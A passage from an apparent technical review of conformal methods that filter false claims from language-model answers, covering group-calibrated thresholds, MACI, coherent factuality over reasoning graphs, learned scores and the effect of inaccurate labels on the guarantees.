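E[f(X) × (correct − (1−α))] = 0,

where "correct" is 1 if the filtered answer contains no false claim and 0 otherwise. If f equals 1 inside a group and 0 outside it, the equation means that correctness within that group is exactly 1−α. This holds for all the groups in F at once, including overlapping ones. It also survives a change in the mix of questions, as long as F contains the function that describes the change and the labels still depend on prompts and responses in the same way.

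If F contains a constant and the length of the answer, the guarantee rules out only a straight-line trend between failures and length. Failures can still be common among very short and very long answers and rare in between. The guarantee also does not cover groups the developer left out of F, or any single question. A filter that guaranteed every question exactly, with no assumptions about the data, would have to delete practically everything. The guarantee for F, like the basic one, is an average over calibration sets.

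Cherian and colleagues tested the method on GPT-3.5-Turbo's biographies of people with Wikipedia pages, using 5,890 biographies for calibration. They allowed up to three false claims per biography because the available scores separated true from false claims poorly. With a single threshold, the failure rate varied with the popularity of the person's page. The fitted threshold held the failure rate near the target at every level of popularity by keeping more claims about people with popular pages and fewer about the rest.

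### Letting the error rate vary

A threshold fitted to a hard question may be accurate and still remove almost the whole answer. Cherian and colleagues therefore also let α depend on the prompt. In one example, GPT-3.5-Turbo explains how often people need a shingles vaccine. Filtering its answer at a 90% probability of correctness removes nearly everything, while lowering the probability to 63% keeps almost the full answer.

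For medical questions, they aimed to keep at least 70% of the claims in each answer, and chose the error rates in three steps.

1. On data kept apart from the calibration set, run the filter at 50 different error rates. For each answer, record the smallest rate from which the filter always keeps at least 70% of the claims.
2. Fit a second quantile regression that predicts this rate from the features. They used the 85th percentile, so that most answers would meet the goal, and limited α to between 0.1 and 0.5.
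3. Calibrate the threshold as before, but use each example's own α in the pinball loss.

The user receives the filtered text with a probability that it contains no false claims. Unlike an ordinary conformal threshold, this method produces probabilities that are calibrated on average within each chosen group of questions and each probability band. For example, among questions in a group with stated probabilities between 70% and 80%, the share of filtered answers with no false claims equals the average stated probability.

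To get this guarantee, the developer has to include the probability bands in F. If F contains only a constant, the method guarantees only that overall correctness matches the average stated probability. In a synthetic test of that setting, the stated probability had no relation to how often the method was right.

On the medical questions, the stated probabilities ranged from 50% to 85%, and most answers kept at least 70% of their claims. Users thus get more text by accepting more errors. For the biographies, the stated probability of no false claims was unlikely to exceed 50%.

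### Training the score to keep more claims

A better score can preserve more text without raising the error rate. Cherian and colleagues combine four scores. Three are Mohri and Hashimoto's frequency, confidence and ordinal scores, and the fourth is the probability the model gives to the token for "true" when asked to judge a claim. Their procedure, conditional boosting, learns the weights for these scores that keep the most claims in held-out answers after calibration.

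Changing the weights also changes the calibrated threshold, so training has to account for both. Training replaces the abrupt switch between keeping and deleting a claim with a smooth curve, so that gradient descent can follow small improvements. It can also calculate how the threshold changes, because the fitted threshold function passes exactly through the safe thresholds of a few calibration examples. After a small change in the weights, the function normally passes through the safe thresholds of the same examples, so solving a small set of linear equations gives the new threshold.

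At α = 0.1, the average share of claims kept on the medical questions rose from 24% with the frequency score alone to 39% with the learned combination. Some of that gain may come from using four scores instead of one, but learned weights also kept substantially more claims than an equally weighted mix of published scores.

Training the score and the error-rate function requires data separate from the calibration data. Cherian and colleagues used 1,421 medical answers for training and another 2,354 for calibration. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo label the claims by comparing them with reference answers, whereas Mohri and Hashimoto labelled their much smaller sets of answers by hand.

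### Multiplying the scores of the claims

*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) objects to variable error rates in medicine and law, where users may need a fixed one. Its method, MACI, keeps the error rate α fixed, calibrates each group separately and changes how the filter combines scores within an answer.

MACI sorts the claims from most to least trusted and multiplies their scores one by one, keeping claims until the product falls below the threshold. With scores of 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, the running products are 0.98, 0.93, 0.84 and 0.50, so a threshold of 0.80 keeps the first three claims. If the scores were true probabilities and the claims were independent, the product would be the probability that all the claims kept so far are true.

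This makes the filter stricter on long answers. Suppose an answer has ten claims, each with a score of 0.95. A threshold of 0.80 on individual claims would keep all ten, although the chance that all are true is only about 60% under the same assumptions. The multiplicative rule keeps four. The guarantee does not need independence or accurate probabilities, since calibration adjusts the threshold to the labelled data. To meet the target exactly, MACI decides at random whether to include one more claim at the boundary, so filtering the same answer again can give a slightly different length.

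Three models (Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3) rate each claim. MACI takes a weighted average of each claim's ratings, then multiplies these averages across claims. Noh and colleagues choose the weights separately for each group, using data outside the calibration set. They tested the method on three datasets of 2,000 answers each, using 1,500 answers per dataset to fit and calibrate the filter. The table shows the average share of claims kept at α = 0.1.

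| Dataset | Single threshold | Cherian and colleagues, fixed α | MACI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 2% | 31% | 50% |
| Biographies | 1% | 11% | 25% |
| Experts' questions | 13% | 17%, but missed the target | 15% |

On the experts' questions, Cherian and colleagues' method left only 85% of answers free of false claims, so its 17% does not count as an advantage. The single-threshold baseline looks unusually weak. Even at α = 0.2, it kept only 2% of the biography claims. Mohri and Hashimoto kept about half with GPT-4 at the same target, though the models and labels differed.

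MACI keeps most of its advantage over Cherian and colleagues' method even without using three models. When Noh and colleagues gave every method the same score, based on resampled answers, MACI kept 49% of claims in the medical answers with the lowest estimated risk of error, while Cherian and colleagues' method kept 41%. With the three-model score, MACI kept 52%. For the highest-risk answers, Cherian and colleagues' method kept 22% of claims, while MACI kept 36% with the shared score and 41% with the three-model score.

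MACI also came closer to the target within groups. At α = 0.2, the method of Cherian and colleagues left between 76% and 85% of answers correct, depending on the type of medical question, while MACI stayed between 79% and 80%. Noh and colleagues attribute the difference to the limits of using linear functions of simple features. But Cherian and colleagues' theorem allows group membership as a feature, which would have extended the guarantee to those groups, so the comparison is stronger evidence against the chosen features than against the framework.

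Another comparison adjusted Cherian and colleagues' variable error rates so that their filter kept about as much biography text as MACI. Their filter kept 26% of claims and left 72% of answers correct, compared with 28% and 90% for MACI. The lower correctness does not violate their guarantee, because their filter also gave lower probabilities of correctness.

Scoring and calibration for 500 test biographies took about 600 seconds with MACI and 1,644 seconds with the method of Cherian and colleagues, which has to generate extra answers. The timing used one scoring model, Llama-3.3-70B, so it may understate the computation needed to run three.

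With 24 groups, correctness under MACI was near the target on average but varied widely between runs. Pooling similar groups into eight clusters reduced this variation, but a group's guarantee then weakens by the distance between its score distribution and its cluster's.

Group thresholds still depend on exchangeability. When Noh and colleagues calibrated on easier medical questions and tested on harder ones at α = 0.1, correctness fell to between 82% and 88%. Resampling the calibration set to resemble the test questions raised it to between 89% and 94%, but in the lowest-risk group the share of claims kept dropped from 57% to 35%.

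### Learning the adjustment from the wording

Groups and hand-picked features require the developer to know in advance where the filter will go wrong. Rubashevskii and colleagues instead use an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt's meaning. A small neural network uses it to predict a suitable cut-off for that question. The method then divides each claim's score by this prediction and calibrates one threshold on the rescaled scores.

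The scores here measure doubt, so the filter keeps low-scoring claims. Suppose the network predicts a cut-off of 0.40 for a question about an invention and 0.20 for one about a landmark, and calibration gives a threshold of 0.9 on the rescaled scores. The actual cut-offs are then 0.36 and 0.18, so the filter would keep a claim with a doubt score of 0.25 in the first answer but remove it from the second.

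The theorem guarantees only average correctness over all questions. The network trains on separate data, so poor predictions cannot break that guarantee, but they can leave some subjects with too many errors. The guarantee is weaker than that of group calibration, which covers each group's correctness rate.

In experiments on 2,400 answers, the predictions were good enough to remove most of the imbalance. Rubashevskii and colleagues used 30% of the answers to train the network, 40% for calibration and 30% for testing. At α = 0.2, the average gap between a category's correctness and the 80% target fell from 3.60 to 0.87 percentage points for Mistral 7B, and from 6.45 to 0.85 for Gemma-3 12B. Setting a separate threshold for each category did slightly better, with gaps of 0.33 and 0.50, but requires knowing each question's category. The method of Cherian and colleagues had gaps of 1.63 and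 2.12, but these came from caution, since its average correctness was above the target in every category.

The adaptive filter improved balance but kept almost no extra text. It kept an average of 3.73 claims per Mistral answer, compared with 3.66 for a single threshold, and 4.82 per Gemma answer, compared with 4.64. Both filters deleted more than 80% of the true claims. The adaptive filter's results also varied more between random splits of the data.

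### Making a doubtful claim vaguer

Jiang and colleagues' method, which replaces a doubtful claim with a vaguer one, also adapts to the question. They sample 100 answers to each question and require the final claim to cover at least a certain number of them. If the threshold is 80 and 90 samples agree, the original answer stands. If the samples are scattered, the claim has to become broad enough to cover 80 of them. The same certified threshold therefore makes some claims vaguer than others, but the guarantee does not adapt to the question, because the risk limit is still an average over all questions.

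Jiang and colleagues compared this with abstention, which answers only when enough of the samples agree. They used Llama-3-8B on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4. When both methods backed off to a similar degree, the vaguer answers were correct much more often than the abstaining system's responses, and every question still got an answer. On the easier Natural Questions, correctness rose steadily as the claims became vaguer, while abstention improved it less consistently.

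With vaguer answers, the small model exceeded GPT-4o's 38.2% accuracy on SimpleQA. This is weak evidence about which system is more useful, because Jiang and colleagues changed the grading to avoid penalising vagueness. When asked where the performer Pepi Litman was born, the model first answered Kyiv, which was wrong. Its later, vaguer answer, "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine", counted as correct.

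Jiang and colleagues estimated how much information each claim adds to its question, to see how much is lost when claims are vaguer. The amount fell steadily as the required number of covered samples rose. Simply asking the model to be less specific gave worse results, and the model often replaced a name with "someone" or "something".

The full procedure takes a lot of computation because each question needs 100 samples and several calls to GPT-4o to group the answers and write the new claims. Calibration also needs labelled questions, about 2,100 in the Natural Questions experiment. Jiang and colleagues therefore trained Llama-3-8B on 3,770 rewriting examples to make a claim vaguer in one step. The trained model improved the accuracy of claims in biographies, but the thresholds were certified on short factual questions, so the guarantee does not extend to biographies.

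The trained model can also make a claim too vague to be useful. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, it started with the claim that Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994. At a moderate confidence setting, it kept only the year. At a higher one, it wrote that Díaz was born on a day that "is not a typical or common birthdate".

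## Removing unsupported steps from a reasoning chain

The filters described so far evaluate each claim separately. This works better for a biography than for a calculation, where steps use the results of earlier steps.

Suppose a museum charges 12 children $8 each and 3 adults $15 each, then gives a quarter of the children's money to charity. A model works out how much the museum keeps:

| Step | Relies on | Doubt score | Correct? |
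|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The children pay 12 × $8 = $96 | the question | 0.30 | yes |
| 2. The charity gets a quarter of $96, or $24 | step 1 | 0.10 | yes |
| 3. The adults pay 3 × $15 = $55 | the question | 0.60 | no |
| 4. Together the visitors pay $96 + $55 = $151 | steps 1 and 3 | 0.40 | only the addition |
| 5. The museum keeps $151 − $24 = $127 | steps 2 and 4 | 0.70 | only the subtraction |

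The adults actually pay $45, so the right answer is $117. Step 4 adds its two numbers correctly, but one of them is wrong. Someone who checks only the addition would label the step true. If a filter then deletes step 3 and keeps step 4, the reader sees a false total and a $55 that no remaining step explains.

Deleting a true step can also do damage. Without step 1, step 2 is still true, but nothing in the text explains the $96.

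### Coherent factuality

In *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025), Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues require each step to be both true and supported. An ordered list of claims y₁, …, yₙ is coherently factual if

for every i, yᵢ is deducible from y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, the question and the ground truth.

The ground truth consists of the facts a solution is allowed to assume, such as the contents of a mathematics textbook. These facts depend on the question. For example, a solution can usually assume that √2 is irrational, but not if the question asks for a proof of it.

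Rubin-Toles and colleagues leave "deducible" undefined because it depends on the reader. Many adults would accept step 2 without step 1, since they can see that 12 × 8 is 96, but a teacher marking schoolwork might not. In the experiments, human annotators judge what is deducible, so the guarantee is relative to their standard.

Every claim in a coherently factual list is true, so the definition is at least as strict as the one Mohri and Hashimoto used. Any opening part of such a list is also coherently factual. The definition doesn't require claims to be relevant, so a well-supported digression would pass, though in the experiments the models' responses consistently addressed the question.

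### The deducibility graph

A deducibility graph records which steps rely on which. Each step is a point, and an arrow runs from each premise to the step that uses it. A step's ancestors are all the steps that lead to it along the arrows, so step 5 in the museum example has steps 1 to 4 as ancestors. A set of steps is closed under ancestors if it contains every ancestor of every step in it. Steps 1 and 2 form a closed set, but steps 1, 2 and 4 do not, because step 3 is an ancestor of step 4 and is missing.

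An ideal graph would also contain a point for the question and the ground truth, with arrows leading from it to everything that truly follows. A developer who had this graph could return all the claims connected to that point and would not need conformal prediction. Since nobody has one, Rubin-Toles and colleagues use an approximate deducibility graph, which contains only the claims and has no loops. It must satisfy two conditions:

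- If some ordering of a closed set is coherently factual, then so is every ordering that puts premises before the steps that use them.
- If no ordering of a closed set is coherently factual, then adding more claims cannot produce one that is.

Every answer provably has such a graph, assuming that a valid deduction stays valid when one adds further correct claims. Extra arrows are allowed, although they can make the filter delete more than necessary. Missing arrows are more serious because they can let the filter keep a step without its support. An ordinary graph also can't represent the fact that either of two premises is enough. If a step follows from a or from b and the graph has an arrow only from a, deleting a removes the step even when b remains.

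A language model draws the graph, at the cost of one more call per answer. Rubin-Toles and colleagues gave GPT-4o the question, the numbered claims and two worked examples. GPT-4o returned a grid of zeros and ones, in which a 1 in row j and column i means that claim j relies on claim i. The instructions told it to include implicit dependencies and to ignore whether the claims were correct. In one of the worked examples, a solution factors x² + 2x + 15 wrongly, and the later steps still depend on that factorisation. (The correction in the prompt is wrong as well, since the expression has no real factors, but this does not affect which steps use which.)

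GPT-4o therefore also drew arrows between false claims in half of the graphs that contained any. The definition does not require these arrows, but they help the filter remove steps that are technically true but useless. In Mohri and Hashimoto's inequality example, an arrow from the false solutions, −7 and 7, to their sum would have made the filter delete the sum too.

### Choosing the steps to keep

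Higher scores mean more doubt, so the filter keeps low-scoring steps. Rubin-Toles and colleagues start from Mohri and Hashimoto's frequency score and reverse it, so a claim gets a high score if it seldom reappears when GPT-4 answers the same question again.

A second version, descendant weighting, passes scores back along the arrows:

new score = (1 − β) × own score + β × median score of the step's descendants

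With β = 0.5, a step that scores 0.60, with a median score of 0.20 among its descendants, gets an adjusted score of 0.40. The idea is that a step deserves more trust if the model is confident about what follows from it. Rubin-Toles and colleagues tried values of β between 0 and 1 and chose 0.5 because it performed well, though an exact guarantee requires fixing β before calibration.

The filter then forms a short list of candidate sets:

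1. Use each score in the answer as a cut-off, and select the steps that score at or below it.
2. Go through the selected steps from premises to conclusions, and delete any step with a missing ancestor.
3. Record the remaining set together with its cut-off.

An answer with m claims has at most m + 1 candidate sets, including the empty one. For the museum problem, with the scores in the first table, they are:

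| Cut-off | Steps selected | Steps left after the ancestor check |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.10 | none | none |
| 0.10 | 2 | none |
| 0.30 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| 0.40 | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2 |
| 0.60 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 0.70 | all | all |

Calibration requires one number for each answer, the lowest cut-off at which the candidate set is not coherently factual. This number is the answer's breaking point. The museum solution has a breaking point of 0.60, because the false step 3 enters the candidate set at that cut-off. An answer without errors has an infinite breaking point.

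Split conformal prediction sorts the n breaking points in the calibration set from largest to smallest and takes the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th as the threshold λ. For a new answer, the filter returns the candidate set with the highest cut-off strictly below λ. Suppose nine calibration answers have these breaking points:

∞, ∞, ∞, 0.80, 0.65, 0.60, 0.50, 0.45, 0.20

At α = 0.2, λ is the eighth value, 0.45. If the museum solution is the new answer, the highest cut-off below 0.45 is 0.40, and the user sees steps 1 and 2. At α = 0.1, λ drops to 0.20 and the user sees nothing. Step 2 is removed even though its doubt score is only 0.10, because its premise does not pass.

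Rubin-Toles and colleagues also tested a simpler method, which runs Mohri and Hashimoto's calibrated filter and then deletes any remaining step that depends on a removed one. The extra deletions remove some further errors, so the output tends to be more accurate than the user asked for and to keep fewer steps at a given target. Calibrating on sets that already include, for each step, all the steps it depends on avoids this, because the threshold then takes the extra deletions into account.

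### What the theorem assumes of the graph

The theorem shows that the filtered answer is coherently factual with probability at least 1 − α and at most 1 − α + 1/(n+1), the same bounds as in the theorem for separate claims.

The lower bound requires only that the examples be exchangeable. By the earlier rank argument, the new answer's breaking point is at least λ with probability at least 1−α. Every candidate set with a cut-off below the breaking point is coherently factual by definition. This argument doesn't depend on the quality of the graphs. If the graphs are bad, more candidate sets contain gaps, the breaking points fall, and calibration compensates with a lower threshold, which removes more text but preserves the guarantee.

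The upper bound does require each graph to be a valid approximate deducibility graph. It also requires every answer to contain at least one error, so that the answer's breaking point is finite.

The lower bound's independence from the graph also assumes that annotators judge whole candidate sets. Rubin-Toles and colleagues call such labels the gold standard. They also used "silver" labels, for which annotators judge each claim once, assuming that its ancestors in the graph are true. This takes far less work than judging every possible subset, because the number of subsets grows exponentially with the length of the answer. With silver labels, a set fails only if it contains a claim labelled false or omits an ancestor of one of its claims. If GPT-4o leaves an arrow out of the graph, these labels can therefore count a set with a gap in its reasoning as a success. The theorem then guarantees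 only coherence according to the graph, and a reader may still find the output incoherent.

### Tests on MATH and FELM

For MATH, Rubin-Toles and colleagues reused the GPT-4 solutions that Mohri and Hashimoto had collected. They used 50 calibration examples and produced both kinds of labels. For FELM, a benchmark of reasoning problems written in words, they had only silver labels.

Calibrating on silver labels for MATH kept the share of coherently factual answers, as measured with gold labels, within the theorem's bounds. At 90% coherent factuality, the filter kept about 80% of the claims. (The abstract gives this figure as 80% or more, and the results section gives it as close to 80%.) At 85% coherent factuality, it kept nearly 90%. Descendant weighting worked best at strict targets, where it kept at least 40% of claims.

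Mohri and Hashimoto's filter, which ignores dependencies between steps, fell short of the coherent factuality targets on MATH and missed them at every error rate on FELM. Another baseline assumed that each step depends on all earlier steps, so it could keep only an initial run of steps, as Cheung and colleagues' procedure does. This baseline kept fewer claims than the filter using GPT-4o graphs at most MATH targets but did better on FELM, where the reasoning is more linear. The graph-based filter was slightly off target on FELM, possibly because of faulty graphs or the lack of gold labels.

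In one FELM problem, the task is to calculate what John paid for six weeks of physical therapy, with two sessions a week, each lasting two hours at $125 an hour. The filter without a graph kept the number of sessions, 12, and the total, 250 × 12 = $3,000, but deleted the step that calculates the $250 cost per session. The graph-based filter kept all three steps. Requiring coherence can also remove the correct answer. In another problem, about how many $1,000 pairs of shoes Jessica could buy in a year, the filter without a graph kept the correct answer, six, while the graph-based filter kept only the steps up to the yearly budget of $6,000. Overall, at α = 0.1, 64% of the error-free outputs contained a correct final answer for both methods.

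Rubin-Toles and colleagues used two language models, rather than human readers, to test whether coherent outputs are easier to check for errors. For GPT-4's outputs, GPT-4o reported nonexistent errors in 17% of the coherent ones and 32% of those filtered without a graph. It missed real errors in 2% and 5%, respectively. Both rates were also lower for coherent outputs in the other three combinations of output model (GPT-4 or Llama-3.1-70B) and judge, though the differences in missed errors were smaller.

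They also returned the filtered steps to the model and asked it to complete the solution. The conference version of the paper reports an error rate of 28% for the first attempts. With coherent steps filtered at α = 0.1, the rate fell to about 11%, compared with 17% for steps filtered without a graph. At α = 0.05, the rates were 10% with the graph and 26% without it. This is good evidence that connected steps are easier to build on. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from filtering, because the comparison had no run in which the model was given its whole unfiltered solution and tried again.

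The evidence on graph quality is limited. Rubin-Toles and colleagues checked ten GPT-4o graphs by hand and found that all were valid and, on average, 1.8 edits from an ideal graph. Of ten graphs by Llama-3.1-70B, four were valid, and the average distance was 10.7 edits. Llama's graphs sometimes contained loops, and the researchers replaced those graphs with a straight line. GPT-4o did poorly on long solutions, and its graphs for biographies were nonsensical because facts about a person have no natural order of deduction.

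The 2025 filter kept a high share of claims on MATH, but Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models*, found that it kept an average of only 17% of the steps on a question-answering dataset and left many answers empty. Their own method instead grows the graph under a calibrated limit.

### Learning the scores through a smooth filter

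The frequency score is low for correct steps that the model rarely repeats. Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026), in *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, therefore learn a score that keeps as many true claims as possible after calibration. Cherian and colleagues had already learned such a score for separate claims by replacing the hard choice between keeping and deleting a claim with a smooth approximation. This is harder when the steps form a graph, because deleting one step also deletes everything that depends on it.

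Hittesdorf and colleagues therefore smooth every operation in the filter. For a step with doubt score r and a cut-off τ, the decision to keep or delete becomes a number between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(τ − r)/T))

At a small temperature T, p is nearly always close to 0 or 1. To enforce ancestor closure, the method takes a weighted geometric mean of p over the step and its ancestors, which is near zero if any ancestor's p is near zero. Multiplying the values would penalise long chains, since three steps at 0.9 have a product of 0.73 but a geometric mean of 0.9. The breaking point becomes a weighted average of the cut-offs, with most weight on high cut-offs that let few false claims through. A smooth approximation replaces the conformal quantile.

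Each round of training uses one part of the training data to set the threshold and another to measure how many true claims survive, then adjusts the score to keep more of them. Hittesdorf and colleagues prove that the smooth version of the filter converges to the original as the temperatures approach their limits in the right order. At the temperatures they used to check this, the two versions made the same decision on 90% to 100% of individual claims. After training, the original filter uses the learned score, so errors in the approximation can make the score worse but cannot invalidate the calibration. The method still starts from a complete solution.

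The tests used 202 MATH problems, which GPT-5-mini solved in an average of 7.3 claims, and 710 FELM problems, with an average of 4.0 claims. The score is a logistic regression on up to 30 features, including frequency, position in the solution, logical consistency with earlier steps and measures of how well connected a step is. The table compares this score with the frequency-based score of Rubin-Toles and colleagues.

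| α | MATH claims kept, frequency-based | MATH claims kept, learned | FELM share kept, frequency-based | FELM share kept, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.73 | 1.76 | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| 0.05 | 1.44 | 2.31 | 41.5% | 46.3% |
| 0.08 | 2.31 | 3.69 | 61.3% | 52.7% |
| 0.10 | 3.33 | 5.99 | 68.9% | 71.2% |

Even with the largest relative gain, 141% on MATH at α = 0.03, the user gets less than a quarter of the average solution. The gain at α = 0.10 matters more in practice, since the share of claims kept rises from about 46% to 82%. On FELM, the frequency-based score kept more claims than the learned filter at error rates between 0.06 and 0.08, though the learned filter was more accurate there than the target required.

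The 46% is far below the roughly 80% that Rubin-Toles and colleagues reported in 2025 for the same kind of filter and target. The solutions, the model that wrote them and the graphs all differed, so it is unclear which caused the drop. Still, the gap suggests that the 80% figure should not be taken as typical, even for mathematics.

On MATH, the learned filter missed its target at four of the eight error rates reported, each time by less than half a percentage point, which could easily be chance. But the exact guarantee requires a separate calibration set, and Hittesdorf and colleagues mention only training, validation and test sets.

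Two cases show what the extra features contribute. A correct 12-step solution used Vieta's formulas, which seldom appeared when the model answered again. The frequency-based filter deleted all 12 steps, while the learned filter kept nine. In another solution, a false claim appeared every time the model answered again, so the frequency-based filter kept it and the six other claims. The learned filter rejected all seven, largely because the false claim had no premises.

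On MATH, a step's connections and position influenced the learned score more than its frequency did. A wrong argument can also be well connected, and Hittesdorf and colleagues warn that the learned combination may not generalise to such reasoning.

### Finding dependencies and rewriting from the last accepted step

GPT-4o's guesses at the dependencies between steps were enough for coherent factuality in 2025, and the lower bound holds even for poor graphs, though better graphs would let the filter keep more text. Mo, Tan and Zhang (2026) therefore overstate the problem in *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* when they object that coherent factuality assumes access to the true dependencies, which may be unavailable in practice.

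Scientific Feasibility Control, a July 2026 method, compares each new step with every earlier one in three ways. A semantic check combines similarity of meaning with a model's estimate of whether one statement entails the other. A mathematical check uses algebra software to see whether the equations share variables or follow from one another. A causal check looks for words such as "because" and "therefore". If the highest of the three results exceeds a fixed threshold, the method adds an arrow between the two steps. Similarity is a doubtful sign of dependence, because two steps can concern the same quantity without either relying on the other.

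The method also tries to repair mistakes. Validators, which combine fixed rules about physical laws with a language model's judgement, score how doubtful each sentence is. Checking stops at the first sentence whose score exceeds the threshold, and the model writes a new continuation from the sentences already accepted. Mo and colleagues describe this as validation in real time, but in their detailed algorithm the model drafts a whole solution on each attempt before any sentence is checked, so everything after the first rejected sentence is wasted. The average problem took 2.16 attempts, about 16 checks and 53 seconds.

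The coverage theorem applies to the final selection of steps from the graph. Fixed rules build the graph from the question and answer, so adding it to each example leaves the examples exchangeable. A separate theorem states that all sentences before the first rejected one are correct, but its proof assumes that the validators accept only correct sentences. Real validators make mistakes, so this theorem gives no guarantee about the text the model continues from.

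| System | PhyX accuracy | PhyX validity | MATH accuracy | MATH validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 45.8% | 76.8% | 42.3% | 81.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.8% | 82.1% | 71.2% | 86.4% |
| Scientific Feasibility Control | 50.1% | 91.7% | 48.9% | 93.2% |

The method's advantage is in validity, which measures whether the reasoning respects scientific principles. On PhyX, a set of physics problems with images, its accuracy is almost the same as that of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, but on MATH it is 22 points lower.

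The method's own contribution is unclear. Mo and colleagues built it on a model called Doubao, but the "no method" row in their component tests repeats the GPT-4 figures, so the gain over Doubao alone is unknown. The component tests also give little evidence that the graph helps. With the step-by-step checks and scientific validators but no graph, the system reached 53.1% accuracy and 92.1% validity on PhyX, both higher than with the graph. Some passages in the paper, including the cost estimates and an account of failed graphs for biographies, match the 2025 paper almost word for word and add no independent evidence.

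## The models that split, score and label the claims

Choosing a conformal threshold takes only sorting and counting. Language models do most of the remaining work in a filter, often as validators, which score or label claims separately from the run that wrote the answer. Besides writing the answer, a filter can involve five jobs:

1. splitting the answer into claims
2. building a graph of which steps depend on which
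3. scoring the claims
4. labelling the claims in the calibration set as true or false
5. merging the surviving claims into readable text

Labelling happens once, before the filter is used. Splitting, graph building and scoring are repeated for every new question, as is merging if the filter includes it. The main filters assign these jobs differently.

| Filter | Writes | Splits | Scores | Labels |
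|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohri and Hashimoto | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | the two researchers |
| Cherian and colleagues, medical questions | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
| Rubin-Toles and colleagues | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | human annotators |
| Chen and colleagues | open models or gpt-5-nano | gpt-5-nano | open models or small entailment models | gpt-5-nano |

Mohri and Hashimoto also use GPT-4 to merge the claims, and Chen and colleagues use gpt-5-nano for this step. Rubin-Toles and colleagues use GPT-4o for the dependency graph and need no merging model, because their filter returns the surviving steps in order.

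Splitting determines the text that the scorer receives. Chen and colleagues' instructions require every claim to name its subject and avoid pronouns, so that it makes sense alone. Cherian and colleagues first divide an answer into sentences, then show GPT-4o similar sentences with reference splits from an earlier dataset. A splitter's mistakes do little harm to the guarantee if the output contains only the claims that survive filtering, because a claim that the splitter leaves out never reaches the user, and one that it invents is scored and labeled like any other. But the developer must keep the same splitter after calibration, because Chen and colleagues list changing it among the ways to break exchangeability.

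### Poor scores and poor labels

A filter can meet its target even with a useless scorer. Suppose every answer has 12 claims, three of them false, and the scorer gives each claim a random number between 0 and 1. An answer's safe threshold is then the highest score among its three false claims. With a large calibration set and α = 0.1, the filter's threshold is about 0.965, since 0.965³ is about 0.9. As required, 90% of the filtered answers contain no false claim, but the filter keeps only 3.5% of the true claims and returns nothing for 66% of the questions. With a perfect scorer, it would keep all nine true claims in every answer.

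Noh and colleagues call these two properties validity, which calibration ensures, and efficiency, which depends on the score. When the error rate varies with the question, a filter with a weak score may still keep plenty of text, but Cherian and colleagues warn that the stated probability of correctness can be too low to be useful.

Calibration gives no such protection against a poor labeller, because the labels define what counts as an error. Imagine that the labeller also judged the new answer, and call a false claim a missed error if the labeller would mark it true. If the text that the filter keeps contains a real error, at least one of two statements must hold:

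- The kept text contains a claim that the labeller would mark false.
- The kept text contains a missed error.

Calibration limits the probability of the first to α. The probability that at least one of two events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so

P(real error in the kept text) ≤ α + P(missed error in the kept text).

True claims that the labeller wrongly marks false do not appear in this bound, since they can only make the filter stricter.

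The earlier example with nine calibration biographies can illustrate both kinds of mistake. The four highest safe thresholds were 0.55, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.92, and at α = 0.2 the threshold λ was the second highest, 0.80. Suppose the two biographies with the highest safe thresholds each contain a single false claim, and the labeller misses both. Their safe thresholds fall to 0, and λ falls to 0.55. Three of the nine filtered biographies then still contain an error, although the labels show an error in only one.

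Suppose instead that the labeller finds every false claim but also labels as false a true claim with a score of 0.97 in each of two biographies. The threshold then rises to 0.97, and the filter deletes nearly every claim.

The second term of the bound concerns only the false claims that score high enough to survive filtering. A labeller that misses 5% of all false claims could miss a much larger share of these if it tends to make the same mistakes as the scorer. The risk is greatest when one model both scores and labels the claims, as GPT-3.5-Turbo did for Cherian and colleagues' medical questions. But as labeller it could compare each claim with a reference answer, so its mistakes need not match those it made as scorer. Language models had also written some of the reference answers. In K-QA, one of the four sets of medical questions, physicians had answered only 201 of the 1,077 questions.

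A missing arrow in the dependency graph only makes the filter stricter with the gold labels for coherent factuality, but it can hide a real gap in the argument with the silver labels, which rely on the graph.

### How accurate are the labels?

Chen and colleagues tested gpt-5-nano on 200 claims from biographies, which two graduate students also labelled independently. The model's labels matched one student's on 76.5% of the claims and the other's on 77.0%, while the students' labels matched each other on only 73.0%. Chen and colleagues conclude that gpt-5-nano labels about as well as an individual person. Because the students disagreed on more than a quarter of the claims, a 5% error target is more precise than the labels used to measure error.

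Agreement rates count missed errors and false alarms together, but only missed errors add to the bound. Chen and colleagues tell the labeller to mark a claim false if the reference text does not support it well or if the case is ambiguous, which makes false alarms more likely.

*IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) applies the same kind of filter to models that describe images. GPT-5.4 labelled claims about birds, cars, dogs and invoices. A human annotator who checked 372 claims agreed with 86.0% of the labels. Cohen's kappa was 0.71, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

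They also measured how wrong labels affect a filter by randomly flipping some of the calibration labels and testing against the original ones. Their filter limits the average share of false claims among those it keeps, and it tests each threshold at a 10% limit. After correcting for up to 20,000 candidate thresholds, they can guarantee only a 17% limit. The results below are for LLaVA-1.5, with 400 images for calibration and 100 for testing.

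| Labels flipped | False claims among those kept | Descriptions with nothing left |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.4% | 25% |
| 5% | 1.2% | 54% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 68% |
| 15% | under 0.1% | 77% |

Random label flips make the filter stricter. Most high-scoring claims are true, so among them the flips mark more true claims as false than false claims as true. The filter then appears to make more errors than it does, and calibration raises the threshold.

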